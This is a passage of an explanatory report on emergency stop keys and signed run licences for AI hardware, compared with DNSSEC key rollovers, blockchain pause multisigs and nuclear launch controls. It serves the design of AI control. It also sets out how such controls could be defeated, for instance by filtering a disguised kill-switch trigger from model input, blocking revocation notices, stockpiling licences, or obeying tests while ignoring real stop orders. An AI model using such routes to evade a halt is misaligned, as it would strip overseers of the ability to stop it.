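JPRS, the company that runs Japan's .jp domain, reports in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026) that KSK-2024 signed its first live key set at 14:00 UTC. Four days later, ICANN announced that it had completed the change as planned but was still assessing reports that some systems were affected.

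The change reached users gradually because resolvers may keep a copy of the root's key set for 48 hours. A resolver that lacked the new key could keep using the old set until its copy expired. *Analyzing the KSK Roll* (Huston, 2018) describes the same pattern after the first change, when signatures from the old key disappeared from a network of measuring devices over two days. In October 2026, a German newsletter's test, reported in Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, found that Google's public resolver was still giving out the old set on the Monday morning after the change.

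The newsletter found two individual failures. An administrator reported that mail servers running Ubuntu 22.04 or older, with signature checking on, had been unable to look up signed domains since Sunday, and that messages were stuck. The owner of an ASUS router reported that its firmware contained only the old key, so lookups failed whenever checking was on. By Tuesday morning, nobody had reported a problem on the mailing list that DNS operators use for such incidents.

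The router seems to have had no working way to learn the new key. A resolver can also lose a key it has already accepted. *Výměna kořenového klíče v DNS proběhne 11. října, otestujte své resolvery*, on the Czech technology site Root.cz, warned before the change that this could happen if an update or a move to another machine erased the resolver's stored data.

Equipment that is switched off while a key is replaced can also miss the change. A spare server stored in December 2024 and restarted in November 2026 would have only the old key, which no longer signs anything, so it couldn't verify the set that contains the new one. Someone would have to install the new trust anchor from another source. The Update Framework avoids this by having a computer work through every version of the root file that it has missed. That would suit AI chips, which may spend months in a warehouse before anyone connects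 them.

### When a machine misses a new stop key

A resolver without the new key stops resolving names. ICANN warned operators in July that without it their networks would suffer "total DNS resolution failures". Users complain within hours, and the operator can then find the cause and install the key. Operators also have a strong reason to prepare.

An AI system that misses a new stop key keeps running normally. The fault may stay hidden for years, until someone sends a genuine halt order and the system rejects it because the signature doesn't match the key it has stored.

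If a company has 10,000 machines and 95% of them have accepted a new stop key, the same share ICANN reported for resolvers, a halt order signed with that key will stop 9,500. The other 500 will keep running, and they could run many copies of a trained model. The company will also have had little reason to find those 500 beforehand, because they were bringing in revenue as usual.

The difference also affects how soon to revoke an old key. Someone who steals the KSK can forge entries for as long as resolvers trust it, so IANA wants to revoke the key as soon as it has a replacement. A thief with a stop key can only cause wrongful stops. If the custodians revoke the key before the machines have its replacement, they could be unable to stop the machines in a real emergency. For a training run, where a wrongful stop does little harm, it would make sense to leave the stolen key valid for a few days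 while the new one is distributed. For a system that hospitals depend on, the custodians might prefer to revoke it immediately and accept a short period without a working stop key. They should always revoke a stolen restart key immediately, since losing it only prolongs a halt.

During a planned key change, the keyholders can sign every halt order with both the old and the new key, so that a machine with either one will obey. The custodians must guard the old key and keep enough of its holders available until the last machine has changed over, so they need to know when that happens.

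Finding out which machines have the new key should be easier than it was for the DNS. ICANN has no list of the world's resolvers and no authority over them, whereas a company or a chip maker can keep a list of its own machines. It could send each one a harmless test order signed with the new key, such as an order to halt a dummy job, and investigate every machine that didn't comply. Because the test covers every step from signature to halt, it could also find a machine that has the right key but doesn't act on it. Catching an owner who had set up machines to obey tests but ignore real orders would require occasionally halting real work.

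A more drastic solution is to make a missing stop key as disruptive as a missing KSK. The machine could be designed to stop running once its stored stop key expired. An outdated key would then cause a wrongful shutdown that the owner would soon notice, rather than going undetected until a stop order failed. But the custodians would have to deliver each new key on time, because a late one would shut down every machine.

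The custodians can avoid most of these replacements by making the stop key a working key, which they can replace without changing any trust anchor. Only a change of the root key would need something like the 30-day wait. That wait would be worthwhile because a thief with the root key could appoint a stop key that nobody intended to use. The machines would then ignore every genuine order, and nobody could tell from their behaviour. A month's delay, with public notice of each pending change, would give the rightful keyholders time to object.

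## Which multi-party keys are already used within minutes, and how are they kept?

Keyholders at several blockchain protocols can freeze hundreds of millions of dollars from wherever they are, and American missile crews train to carry out a launch order within minutes. Neither group has to open a safe in a distant building first. Both groups also have a record of failures, some of which would also affect a stop key.

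### Who can pause a blockchain protocol

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. The protocols discussed here run on blockchains as smart contracts, which are programs that hold users' money and pay it out under fixed rules. A thief who finds a mistake in the rules can use it to take the money, and no bank can reverse the transfer. Many protocols therefore let a few keyholders pause a contract. These keyholders usually share a multisig, a contract that acts once m of its n listed keys have signed. Larger decisions go to a vote of the people who own the protocol's tokens, who together form a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation).

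The thresholds below come from Optimism's *Stage 1 Roles and Requirements*, Lido's *Emergency Brakes*, Aave's community page and Arbitrum DAO's *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO*. Optimism and Arbitrum are networks built on top of the Ethereum blockchain, Aave is a lending protocol, and Lido pools users' deposits to earn rewards. Lido's row describes a power that ran until 1 March 2026.

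| Protocol | To pause or act in an emergency | To resume or upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Optimism | One pause key | Three quarters of the Security Council to resume; the council and the Optimism Foundation together to upgrade |
| Lido | Three of six committee members, once only | The pause ends after 11 days; a token-holder vote to change the contracts |
| Aave | Four of seven guardians | A token-holder vote to upgrade, which five of nine other guardians can veto |
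| Arbitrum | Nine of twelve council members, without delay | The same nine of twelve, but routine upgrades wait at least 11 days |

At Optimism and Lido, pausing takes fewer people than making lasting changes. Lewellen, who co-wrote a guide to security councils published by the auditing firm OpenZeppelin, also recommends requiring a simple majority to pause and a higher threshold to upgrade. Lido's reason is that a token-holder vote may take several days, and a temporary pause gives voters time to investigate and agree on a repair.

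Arbitrum's council needs nine signatures even in an emergency because its emergency power goes beyond pausing. The council can install any software at once, including software that would take users' money. For routine upgrades, Arbitrum adds a delay so that users who object can withdraw their funds first. A change reviewed by the auditing firm ChainSecurity raised the number of signatures these upgrades need from seven to nine.

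Under a nine-of-twelve rule, any four members can block an action, so Arbitrum recommends that no organisation have more than three people on the council. Optimism's early *Security Council Charter v0.1* has a weaker rule for countries, requiring only that the members living in any one country be fewer than the number needed to sign. On a council of twelve that needs nine signatures, eight members could then live in the same country. Its government couldn't force the council to sign by pressuring those eight, but it could easily stop the council from signing.

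### A key that can only pause

According to Optimism's *Security Council Safe*, nobody can expect the council to react quickly in an emergency, so it shares its power to pause with a deputy.

At first the deputy relied on pause transactions signed in advance. The Optimism Foundation authorised two companies, OP Labs and Coinbase, to keep these ready. Under OP Labs' instructions, its on-call security engineer logs in with a physical security key, connects to the company's private network and sends a single command. A server then fetches the stored transaction and publishes it. The engineer can do this alone because the foundation's keyholders have already signed.

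The orders were tiresome to maintain because certain upgrades required the foundation's keyholders to sign them all again. OP Labs' *Proposal Preview* therefore suggested replacing the orders with a dedicated pause key, which the foundation would change about every three months and could share with outside organisations. The voters agreed, and the change took effect on 22 March 2025, according to Optimism's voting record (2025).

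OP Labs argues that the new key is no more dangerous than the old orders, since in both cases somebody holds a secret that can trigger a pause. But a stolen order works once, whereas a stolen key can sign new orders, so a great deal depends on what the contract lets the key do. The specification, Optimism's *DeputyPauseModule*, sets these limits and safeguards:

- The key can authorise a pause and nothing else.
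- Each order includes a number that the contract accepts only once, and it names the contract and blockchain it is meant for. Nobody can replay it.
- Anyone may deliver a signed order. An attacker therefore can't silence the keyholder by emptying the account that pays the network's fees.
- The foundation can appoint a new key only with a valid signature from it, which shows that the key works.
- The key must keep working even if someone has stolen it, until the foundation replaces it.

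The last rule risks a wrongful pause to avoid missing a necessary one. A time limit reduces the harm: a pause lasts at most three months, or six if someone pauses one chain first and then the whole group. After that, nobody can pause again until the council resets the mechanism. If the council did nothing after a thief's pause, the network would eventually reopen with no pause available for a real emergency.

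The specification requires that people be able to carry out a pause within 30 minutes of authorising it. This limit doesn't include the time they take to notice an attack and decide to pause. The pause itself may also take longer than 30 minutes, because the specification elsewhere assumes that Ethereum will process a transaction within a reasonable time and gives one hour as an example.

It also contains a discrepancy that the designers of a stop order should avoid. The text requires the signature to cover both the one-use number and the scope of the pause, but the message format it lists has no field for the scope. In a contract built from that format, whoever delivered the order could change its scope from one chain to all of them without invalidating the signature.

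### How long real pauses took

On 18 April 2026, a thief took 116,500 tokens, worth about $292 million, from a contract that Kelp DAO used to move assets between blockchains. Galaxy, a digital-asset firm, puts the theft at 17:35 UTC. The Block's *Kelp DAO's rsETH bridge apparently exploited for roughly $292 million* (2026) reports that the holders of Kelp's emergency multisig froze its main contracts about 46 minutes later, which blocked two further attempts by the thief. The first loss happened in a single transaction, so a faster group of keyholders could have prevented it only by acting before it began.

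Two days after the theft, Arbitrum's council froze 30,766 ether linked to it, worth about $71 million, or roughly a quarter of the stolen funds. The council acted on information from law enforcement, according to *Arbitrum Security Council Freezes Funds After KelpDAO Exploit* (Miller, 2026). Collecting nine signatures probably took little of the two days. The council had to establish whose money it was freezing, and an error would have cost an innocent owner $71 million.

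Reopening took much longer. EarnETH, a Lido product exposed to the stolen token, suspended deposits and withdrawals for 27 days, according to Lido's *Kelp Incident Review*. Its users lost nothing in the end, partly because Lido's DAO contributed about 2,644 ether. Most of that went to a general relief effort for the token, and 144 ether covered EarnETH's own losses. The long halt gave the DAO time to decide who would cover the losses.

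Software paused pools on the exchange protocol Balancer during an attack in November 2025. Rekt's *Balancer* reports that emergency controls run by the security firm Hypernative triggered on every affected network within 20 minutes of the first alert. A minute later, every pool that Balancer could still pause was frozen. By then the thief had taken more than $116 million.

Most of the damage was in older pools that nobody could pause any more, because Balancer had let its keyholders pause each pool only for a limited period after its launch. According to the news site ForkLog, relaying Balancer's preliminary report, the newer pools avoided heavy losses because of the automatic pause. The expiry date was meant to protect users from the keyholders, but the older pools still held millions of dollars after the keyholders had lost the power to pause them. It is safer to put an expiry date on each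 halt, as Optimism does, than on the power to order one.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) compares 705 such thefts and failures. It sorts the possible responses by who could trigger them and how much they stopped, from a single account to a whole network. The median time to contain an incident was about 30 minutes for fixed groups of keyholders, about 90 minutes for councils with delegated powers, and days for token-holder votes, according to *Legitimate Overrides*, a forum post that presents the same data.

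These medians don't measure the delay that each extra signature causes, because the groups face different incidents and voters often decide what to do with money that somebody else has already frozen. After a theft at the exchange Cetus in May 2025, for example, the operators of the Sui blockchain froze $162 million, and a vote on recovering it followed. The paper reports only partial support for the model's prediction about scope, although the post claims that the data confirm all three predictions. The paper did find that narrow interventions contained losses at least as often as broad ones and were slightly faster.

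### Signing together without meeting

In a multisig, each keyholder signs the same message with their own key, and the contract counts the valid signatures. The signatures can arrive in any order, and afterwards everyone can see which keys took part. But whoever checks the signatures needs an up-to-date list of all the keys.

A threshold signature, like the one made with the split RSA key earlier, looks like any ordinary signature. The machine that checks it stores a single public key and can't tell how many people signed. FROST, which stands for Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold, is a widely studied scheme of this kind. Its published specification, RFC 9591, dates from 2024. The procedure has two rounds:

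1. Each keyholder generates secret one-time numbers and sends a coordinator disguised versions of them, from which nobody can recover the originals.
2. The coordinator picks enough keyholders to meet the threshold and sends them the message with the disguised numbers of everyone in the group. Each of them replies with a single number, and the coordinator adds up the replies.

The first round doesn't depend on the message being signed, so the keyholders can complete it weeks in advance and store a supply of one-time numbers. In an emergency, they then need only one exchange of messages.

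The line from the first section shows how the second round works. Suppose the private key is 6 and the line rises by 3 at each step, so the first three keyholders have the shares 9, 12 and 15. Any two shares are enough to find the key. With the first two, it is twice the first minus the second: 2 × 9 − 12 = 6. The keyholders don't calculate this, because one of them would then know the key. Instead, they use one-time numbers, say 4 and 7. The message and the disguised numbers determine another number, the challenge, which is 5 here.

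- The first keyholder sends 4 + 5 × (2 × 9) = 94.
- The second sends 7 − 5 × 12 = −53.
- The coordinator adds them and gets 41.

Someone who had the whole key and used 4 + 7 = 11 as the one-time number would have obtained the same result: 11 + 5 × 6 = 41. The coordinator therefore has a valid response, and nobody has reassembled the key. (Real FROST works with remainders of very large numbers. It also gives each keyholder two one-time numbers per signature, which blocks an attack that uses many signing sessions at once.)

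Keyholders must never reuse a one-time number. If the first keyholder used 4 again with a challenge of 6, she would send 4 + 6 × 18 = 112. An eavesdropper could subtract 94 from 112, get 18, and halve it to find her share. Keyholders who prepare the first round in advance therefore need software that reliably deletes each number after use, even if a computer crashes or someone restores it from a backup.

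FROST has another drawback for urgent orders because the coordinator has to choose the group before anyone replies. If one member doesn't answer, the group's other replies are useless. Suppose a key needs three of seven keyholders, each with a 0.6 probability of answering within five minutes, as assumed earlier. A contract that accepts any three signatures succeeds 90% of the time, compared with 22% for a coordinator who picks three people and waits for all of them.

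The coordinator can first ask who is available, which requires another exchange of messages, or the software can try all 35 possible groups of three at once. Each keyholder belongs to 15 of these groups, so a single approval on her device would use up 15 sets of one-time numbers. A computer can handle this easily, but the designers have to plan for it.

### Approving something other than what is on the screen

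On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether from Bybit, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea. Bybit kept the money in a multisig wallet. The thieves altered the website of Safe, the company whose software the keyholders used to prepare and approve transactions. The website showed a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets but sent the keyholders' signing devices a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet. The devices couldn't display this transaction in an easily readable form. The keyholders approved it, so the thieves gained control of the wallet without stealing its keys.

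Having several keyholders gave little protection here because they all relied on the same website and checked the same falsified display.

Participants in a DNSSEC ceremony guard against this substitution by comparing the file's hash with the one that Verisign reports through a separate channel. Similarly, one of Bybit's keyholders could have prepared the intended transfer with separate software, calculated its hash and read it to the others over the telephone. They would have seen that it did not match the hash on their devices. This check takes a minute or two, so it is possible even in an emergency. It fails if the person reading the hash took it from the same falsified website.

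A matching hash also doesn't show that the order is a good one. Runtime Verification (2026), a software analysis firm, attributes the theft of $285 million from the trading protocol Drift in April 2026 to a several-week campaign to deceive its multisig keyholders. Such deception can lead people to approve a transaction even when it is shown to them accurately.

Automated keyholders can be misled too. Kelp had set up its system to rely on a single verifier, run by the company LayerZero, to confirm messages from other blockchains. According to Galaxy, LayerZero's own investigation found that the attackers had fed the verifier false information rather than stealing a key. The verifier then confirmed a transfer that no one had requested. More verifiers would have helped only if they had gotten their information from other sources.

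Restricting what a key can do removes much of the danger. A thief who tricked the holder of Optimism's pause key into signing a transfer would gain nothing, because the contract accepts only pauses from that key. Orders are also easier to display when there are only a few possible ones. A signing device with a small screen can show "halt run 41" in full, whereas the transaction at Bybit was a string of code. The holder of such a key could still be tricked into halting the wrong system, or into halting the right one because of a false alarm.

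### Always and never

Nuclear forces have worked on a related problem since the 1950s. *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), by the political scientist Peter Feaver, describes the central demand as "always/never": the weapons should always work when the proper authority orders their use, and never otherwise. A failure of "always" corresponds to a missed stop, and a failure of "never" to a wrongful one. But nobody can take back a launch, so a wrongful launch is far worse than most wrongful stops.

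The launch keys for American Minuteman missiles are the best-documented example. The outline below draws on public accounts from the Congressional Research Service; the National Park Service, which preserves a former launch site in South Dakota; and Bruce Blair, a former launch officer and scholar of nuclear command. The current codes and many technical details are secret.

1. The president, who alone has the authority to order a launch, confirms his identity to military commanders with a code from a card.
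2. The commanders send the crews a short coded message that refers to a plan drawn up in advance.
3. In each underground launch centre, two officers decode the message. They open a safe with two locks, one for each officer, and compare the message with a sealed authenticator inside.
4. The two officers turn their launch keys at the same time. The switches are too far apart for one person to turn both.
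5. A second launch centre has to do the same. If only one centre sends the launch command, a timer starts, and another centre can cancel the command before the time runs out.

Blair estimated that land-based missiles could leave their silos about five minutes after the president's decision. The system can be this fast because the people, keys, plans and authenticators are already in place, and the message only has to identify a plan and prove where it came from.

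In the final step, two centres can launch without delay, but when only one has sent the command, any other centre can hold it back. The timer also lets a sole surviving centre launch after an enemy has destroyed the rest, because nobody is left to cancel its command. The designers therefore relied on two people in one room to guard against the ordinary risk of one rogue officer, and on the other centres in case both officers were rogue.

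The American military's two-person rule requires two people who can each recognise an incorrect or unauthorised step by the other. A threshold scheme can't check whether its signers have this ability. At Bybit, the contract counted the signatures correctly, but the signers couldn't recognise that the step they were approving was wrong.

A sealed authenticator, like a trust anchor, lets the recipient check an order without telephoning anyone. But it is closer to a shared password, because the sender and the recipient have matching codes. Anyone who secretly copied a crew's card could make a forged order look genuine, so the card is sealed to reveal copying. A machine with a public key is safer, because a thief who copies that key still can't sign anything. It would therefore be sensible to give AI hardware only public keys and to use sealed codes, if at all, for checking telephone calls between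 people.

Feaver and others have shown that military and civilian leaders often disagreed about the balance between "always" and "never". In the 1960s, civilian officials pressed for locks that made weapons unusable without a code, while many officers feared that the codes might not arrive in wartime. Blair claimed in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the codes for its Minuteman missiles at eight zeros until 1977 so that the lock could never delay a launch. The Air Force told Congress in 2014 that it had never used such a code to enable a Minuteman missile, and the public evidence doesn't settle the matter. If Blair was right, the people who cared most about speed had disabled a safeguard that their superiors believed was working. IANA's public PIN similarly weakens the protection on its smart cards, but IANA published the choice, so outsiders can take it into account.

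The arrangement protects against forged orders and disobedient crews, but not against a reckless president, because the two-person rule doesn't apply to his decision. In 1973, Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a launch officer, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the training and later discharged him. In its view, his job was to verify that an order was genuine, not to judge whether it was wise. Participants in a DNSSEC ceremony have a similarly limited task. Limiting the task this way helps launch crews act fast, because they have nothing to debate, but it means that someone else has to judge the order before it goes out.

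### People on duty, and practice

A credential that a keyholder carries is useful only if she responds when called. Missile crews have the most expensive solution, which is to keep two officers on duty in every launch centre at all hours. OP Labs has a security engineer on call. Arbitrum's council has neither arrangement. Instead, under the duties published in *Security Council Members*, its members are expected to live in different time zones and be reachable in an emergency. Each must also keep a hardware wallet (a small signing device) solely for council business, which reduces the chance that malware from other activities reaches the key.

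Aave's pause guardians have published some of the best evidence on how fast keyholders sign. Over twelve months, individual keyholders' median signing times ranged from less than a minute to about 20 minutes, and most were between 2 and 10. These times are encouraging for people who don't sit at a console all day. But they cover only transactions that went ahead, so they leave out any call that too few people answered. They also exclude the time it took to discover the problem.

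Aave used to have a larger group. *[ARFC] Renewal of Aave Guardian* (2024) proposed nine guardians, most of them named companies, with five signatures required. Changing to four of seven does little by itself to speed up signing. If each person answers with probability 0.6, the chance of reaching enough of them falls slightly, from 0.73 to 0.71. Any gain has to come from choosing people who respond more reliably. Aave now withholds the names of the seven so that criminals can't target them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the seven are independent of one another. Outsiders can try to check this for the volunteers who attend DNSSEC ceremonies.

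The protocols also test their keyholders. Under Optimism's early charter, a council member who can't prove within a set time that she still has access to her key automatically loses her seat. Aave plans four announced checks a year and one surprise exercise. The surprise exercise is more informative, because keyholders who know the date can make sure they are at home with their devices charged. OP Labs asked for permission to pause the real network during training, since a rehearsal on a test network can't show that the real contract will respond.

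Frequent testing doesn't guarantee honest results. In January 2014, the Air Force disclosed that dozens of missile officers at Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana had cheated on their monthly proficiency tests or known of others cheating. The pass mark was 90%, but officers believed they needed perfect scores to be promoted, and some texted the answers to others. Nine commanders lost their posts. Because superiors had turned a readiness test into a contest for promotion, the scores were a poor measure of both the crews' readiness and who deserved promotion.

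## Can an AI system be stopped by withholding a signature instead of sending one?

A stop order works only if it reaches the machine, and whoever runs the machine may be able to prevent that. *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor* (Forzani, 2026) presents a circuit that halts or slows a graphics processor when it receives a valid 64-byte trigger. Checking the trigger takes about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a microsecond, which is fast enough. Forzani also tried disguising the trigger as ordinary sentences in the text a model processes, but found that statistical analysis could pick those sentences out. Someone who wanted to keep a system running could therefore look for the order and filter it out.

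A run licence is a short-lived signed permission that a machine needs to keep running, so the keyholders can stop the machine by declining to sign the next one. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, chose this arrangement because there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to shielded chips in an unknown place with no internet connection. Chips that need a run licence stop if they are cut off from all messages.

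Each run licence is in effect a small restart order, so stealing or losing a licence key has the opposite effect to stealing or losing a stop key. A thief can keep machines running after the keyholders have decided to halt them, and if the custodians lose the key, all the machines stop.

DNSSEC can already be stopped by withholding a signature, although nobody designed it for that purpose. If IANA had cancelled the ceremony of August 2026 and held no other, the last signature on the root's key set would have expired around 10 October. Resolvers that check signatures would then have stopped resolving names, but their operators could have restored service by turning off the checking. A licence that an AI system needs to keep running has to be harder to bypass, which is why most proposals put the check inside the chip.

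### How long a machine keeps running

Suppose each licence lasts for a time T and the machine receives the next one just as the old one expires. If the keyholders decide to stop the machine right after a renewal, it runs for another T, but if they decide right before the next renewal, it stops almost at once. If the decision is equally likely to come at any time between renewals, the machine runs for another T/2 on average.

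If the machine already has k further licences in stock, it can use them all before it stops, so the wait is between kT and (k + 1)T. With ten-minute licences and two in stock, the machine stops 20 to 30 minutes after the decision.

IANA's signatures overlap. Each is valid for 21 days, but a new one takes effect about every ten, so the current one always has between 11 and 21 days left. Each further signature in stock therefore adds about ten days, not 21. IANA delivers a whole quarter's signatures at once, so Verisign's stock rose from about 59 days just before the August ceremony to about 151 days just after it. The last row of the table assumes that ceremonies are three months apart.

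| Licence | Shortest wait | Average wait | Longest wait | Signatures per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten minutes, none in stock | 0 | 5 minutes | 10 minutes | 52,560 |
| Ten minutes, two in stock | 20 minutes | 25 minutes | 30 minutes | 52,560 |
| DNSSEC, none in stock | 11 days | 16 days | 21 days | 36 |
| DNSSEC, as delivered | 59 days | 105 days | 151 days | 36 |

A stock of extra signatures delays a halt only if the machine's owner has it. IANA could still withhold any that it had kept.

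Some proposed licences expire after a fixed amount of computing instead of a fixed time. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a licence as a temporary password that unlocks a set number of operations or memory transfers, after which the chip stops or runs at reduced capacity. Keyholders who refuse to renew such a licence know how much more computing the chip can do, but not when it will finish, because the owner could run the chip slowly and make the licence last for months.

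### Why an online key has to sign

If a company has 10,000 machines and each needs its own ten-minute licence, someone has to produce about 526 million signatures a year, or 17 a second. Petrie's 2025 design needs far more, because each chip has thousands of "security blocks" that each need a licence. In one calculation he assumes a million chips, 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A root key ceremony takes about two hours to produce its first signature, and in that time a machine would use up twelve ten-minute licences.

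The keyholders could instead meet once a year and sign all 52,560 licences for a machine in advance, each valid for its own ten minutes. If they gave these to the machine's owner, the owner could run it all year without further permission. Someone else would have to keep the licences and release one every ten minutes, and that person would decide in practice when the machine stops. Petrie's main design rules out advance signing because each block generates a random number when it requests a licence and accepts only a licence for that number. This also prevents the owner from reusing an old licence.

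An online working key therefore has to sign the licences, and a root key kept in a safe certifies the working key. Verisign's safeguards for its zone signing key would suit this arrangement. The company keeps its online hardware security modules in locked cabinets, in areas under dual control with biometric checks. Staff who can physically reach the modules may not hold the secret shares for them. Signing the zone takes either two trusted people or one trusted person and an automated process, so nobody has to assemble a quorum for every signature.

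To halt the machines quickly, the keyholders have to tell the online signer to stop issuing licences. That message needs authentication like any other stop order, but it goes to one server that the custodians control, which they can reach and test more easily than 10,000 machines that belong to someone else.

If a thief has copied the working key, or its operator ignores the order, the root keyholders can revoke the key. But if the machines' owner blocks the revocation notice, the keyholders have to wait for the key's certificate to expire. With a 30-day certificate, the machines could run for up to 30 days and ten minutes.

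### How many refusals it takes

The root keyholders could shorten that wait by renewing the working key's certificate every day, perhaps signing from home as Sigstore's keyholders do. The machines would then stop if too few keyholders signed, whether the others had refused or were ill or out of reach. The table assumes that each of seven keyholders has a 95% chance of signing on any given day, independently of the others.

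| Signatures needed each day | Refusals that stop the machines | Expected accidental stops |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 5 | One in about 450 years |
| 4 of 7 | 4 | One in about 14 years |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 1.4 a year |
| 6 of 7 | 2 | 16 a year |
| 7 of 7 | 1 | 110 a year |

With a one-of-seven stop key, any one keyholder can halt the machines. To let any one keyholder halt them by withholding a signature instead, the system would have to require all seven signatures every day, and missed signatures would stop the machines by accident on almost a third of days.

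One spare certificate would make accidental stops much rarer. Under the five-of-seven rule, an accidental stop would then require two days in a row with too few signers, which would happen about once in 200 years if absences on different days were independent. Real absences would often be related, for instance over a holiday, so accidental stops would be more frequent than that. The spare would also make every halt by refusal take a day longer.

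### Who would hold the keys to AI chips

*Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), from the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), made one of the early detailed proposals. A security module on each data-centre chip would block the chip unless its firmware was up to date and, where the rules required one, it had a current operating licence. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out how a firmware update could add such licences to existing chips. His 2025 design would build the licence check into the circuits of future chips.

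*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry and colleagues, discusses similar licences and a "start switch" that several parties would control together for large training runs. *Resourced Authority* (2026) formally models how the people affected by AI agents could help govern them, and uses a signed compute licence to enforce those people's decisions.

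| Proposal | Who would sign | Signatures needed | How long a licence lasts | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS: operating licence | The chip maker or a regulator | No number in its summary | Renewed "periodically" | Today's chips have some of the parts; adequate security would take 18 months to 4 years |
| *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*: start switch | Regulators, auditors or an international body | All parties | One approval per workload | Speculative, by its own description |
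| Petrie: firmware licence | One or more regulators | Possibly two thirds of them | For example, 10¹⁵ clock cycles | A design, with three months estimated for a proof of concept |
| Petrie: embedded off-switch | Left open, perhaps regulators or treaty members | A quorum of unstated size | From half a day to a month | A design on paper |
| *Resourced Authority* | Stakeholders' representatives, a regulator or an escrow agent | A threshold is one option | A fixed window and computing budget | A formal model |

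A chip running at one to two billion cycles a second would use up 10¹⁵ cycles in about 6 to 12 days. So none of the chip licences with a stated lifetime would stop a system within minutes. Even with two licences a day, the average wait for the current one to expire is six hours. Such licences would be more useful against stolen or smuggled chips, or against an owner who ignores a stop order.

Petrie's firmware design also shows why licences are hard to shorten much. Each licence names one chip and has a serial number higher than any the chip has used before. The chip checks the signature, permanently records the number so that it can't use the licence twice, and counts down its allowance of cycles. The safest place for the record is a set of fuses that the chip can blow but never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence uses up one fuse, a chip with 100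 spare fuses and a five-year life needs licences that last at least 18 days. Ten-minute licences would take more than 260,000 fuses. In Petrie's alternative, the chip sends a fresh random number with each request, which needs no permanent record but requires a reply from the regulator.

Owners might also stockpile licences to prepare for a halt. Petrie suggests that regulators issue new licences only after a chip produces signed evidence that it has used up the old ones.

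The chip maker's firmware signing key is the real root key in this design, above the regulator's key. The chip gets the regulator's public key from its firmware, which the maker signs, so anyone who can sign firmware can replace the regulator's key or remove the licence check. Petrie thinks that chip makers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they would have a conflict of interest, yet his design lets them overrule whoever does.

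In the 2025 design, the public key is wired into the chip and nobody can replace it. A thief with the matching private key could license those chips for as long as they work. Petrie proposes requiring several parties to sign and using different keys for different batches of chips. Wiring in a root key that only certifies working keys would be safer still. In his design, however, the wired-in key checks the licences directly, so the matching private key would have to be used every day and last as long as the hardware.

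Unlike a run licence, the start switch requires signatures only before a workload begins, and the chips won't process the workload until all the parties have signed it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares this to the locks that require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. Once a three-month training run has begun, a party that changes its mind has no signature left to withhold. To let the parties stop the run, the chips would have to require new signatures at intervals. The parties would also need to know enough about the run to judge its risk, and the developer may want to keep some of those details secret.

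*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a chip whose rules can change after it is sold. A separate processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure monitors the chip's use, and its makers could configure it to accept only rule updates approved by chosen stakeholders. The keys those stakeholders use to approve updates would then control what every future licence permits, so they would need protection similar to a root key's.

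### What already runs

Working software already uses run licences on a small scale. *HearthNet* (2026), whose code is public, lets AI agents operate the devices in a home. A component called Rupert checks each request against a policy and issues a short-lived "lease" for one device and operation. The device's adapter rejects any command whose lease is missing, expired or out of scope. When the leases stop, the agents can no longer change anything in the house, though the models behind them keep running.

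*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) gives a formal rule for such leases. Every protected action needs a currently valid lease, and that one lease must cover all the action's effects. Otherwise an agent could combine two narrow permissions to do something that neither was meant to allow.

In hardware, the closest equivalent in wide use is a tracking tool. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* reports that Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre processors. It verifies which chips a customer has and where they are, and Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to use it. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that the Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require chipmakers to track advanced processors and tell the government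 if they suspect that some have reached prohibited users. An issuer could use such tracking to identify which chips to stop licensing, but tracking doesn't make a chip need a licence to run.

### When the network fails

An obvious objection to run licences is that an outage can stop the machine by accident. A machine that receives no new licence can't tell whether the keyholders refused or a cable broke. To keep running through any outage of up to an hour, it must always have at least an hour left on its licence, so it will also run for at least an hour after a refusal. For example, if licences lasted 70 minutes and were renewed every ten, the machine would stop 60 to 70 minutes after the keyholders refused. Whatever numbers the designers choose, the wait for a halt is at least as long as the longest outage they want the machine to survive.

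Petrie recommends licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices as backup. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) likewise proposes that chips verify their licences offline and renew them when a connection or a delivery is available. It adds that a chip could slow down instead of shutting off when its licence expires. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes circuits that could slow chosen workloads by degrees. Slowing chips instead of shutting them off would make an accidental lapse less harmful to a hospital, but it would also let a dangerous system keep running at a lower speed.

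Long licences don't protect against power cuts in Petrie's 2025 design, because a chip's allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power. After a blackout, no chip could compute until it had fresh licences, and the blackout might also have taken down the network. His firmware design reduces this problem because a restarted chip can load an unused licence from its own memory, although it loses whatever remained of the previous one.

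The custodians can avoid much of the delay by sending a signed stop order, which halts connected machines at once, and also refusing to renew the licences. An owner who blocks the order can keep his machines running only until his licence expires. The licence no longer has to provide the fast stop, so it can last for days, and a short outage then does no harm.

### What an issuer could demand

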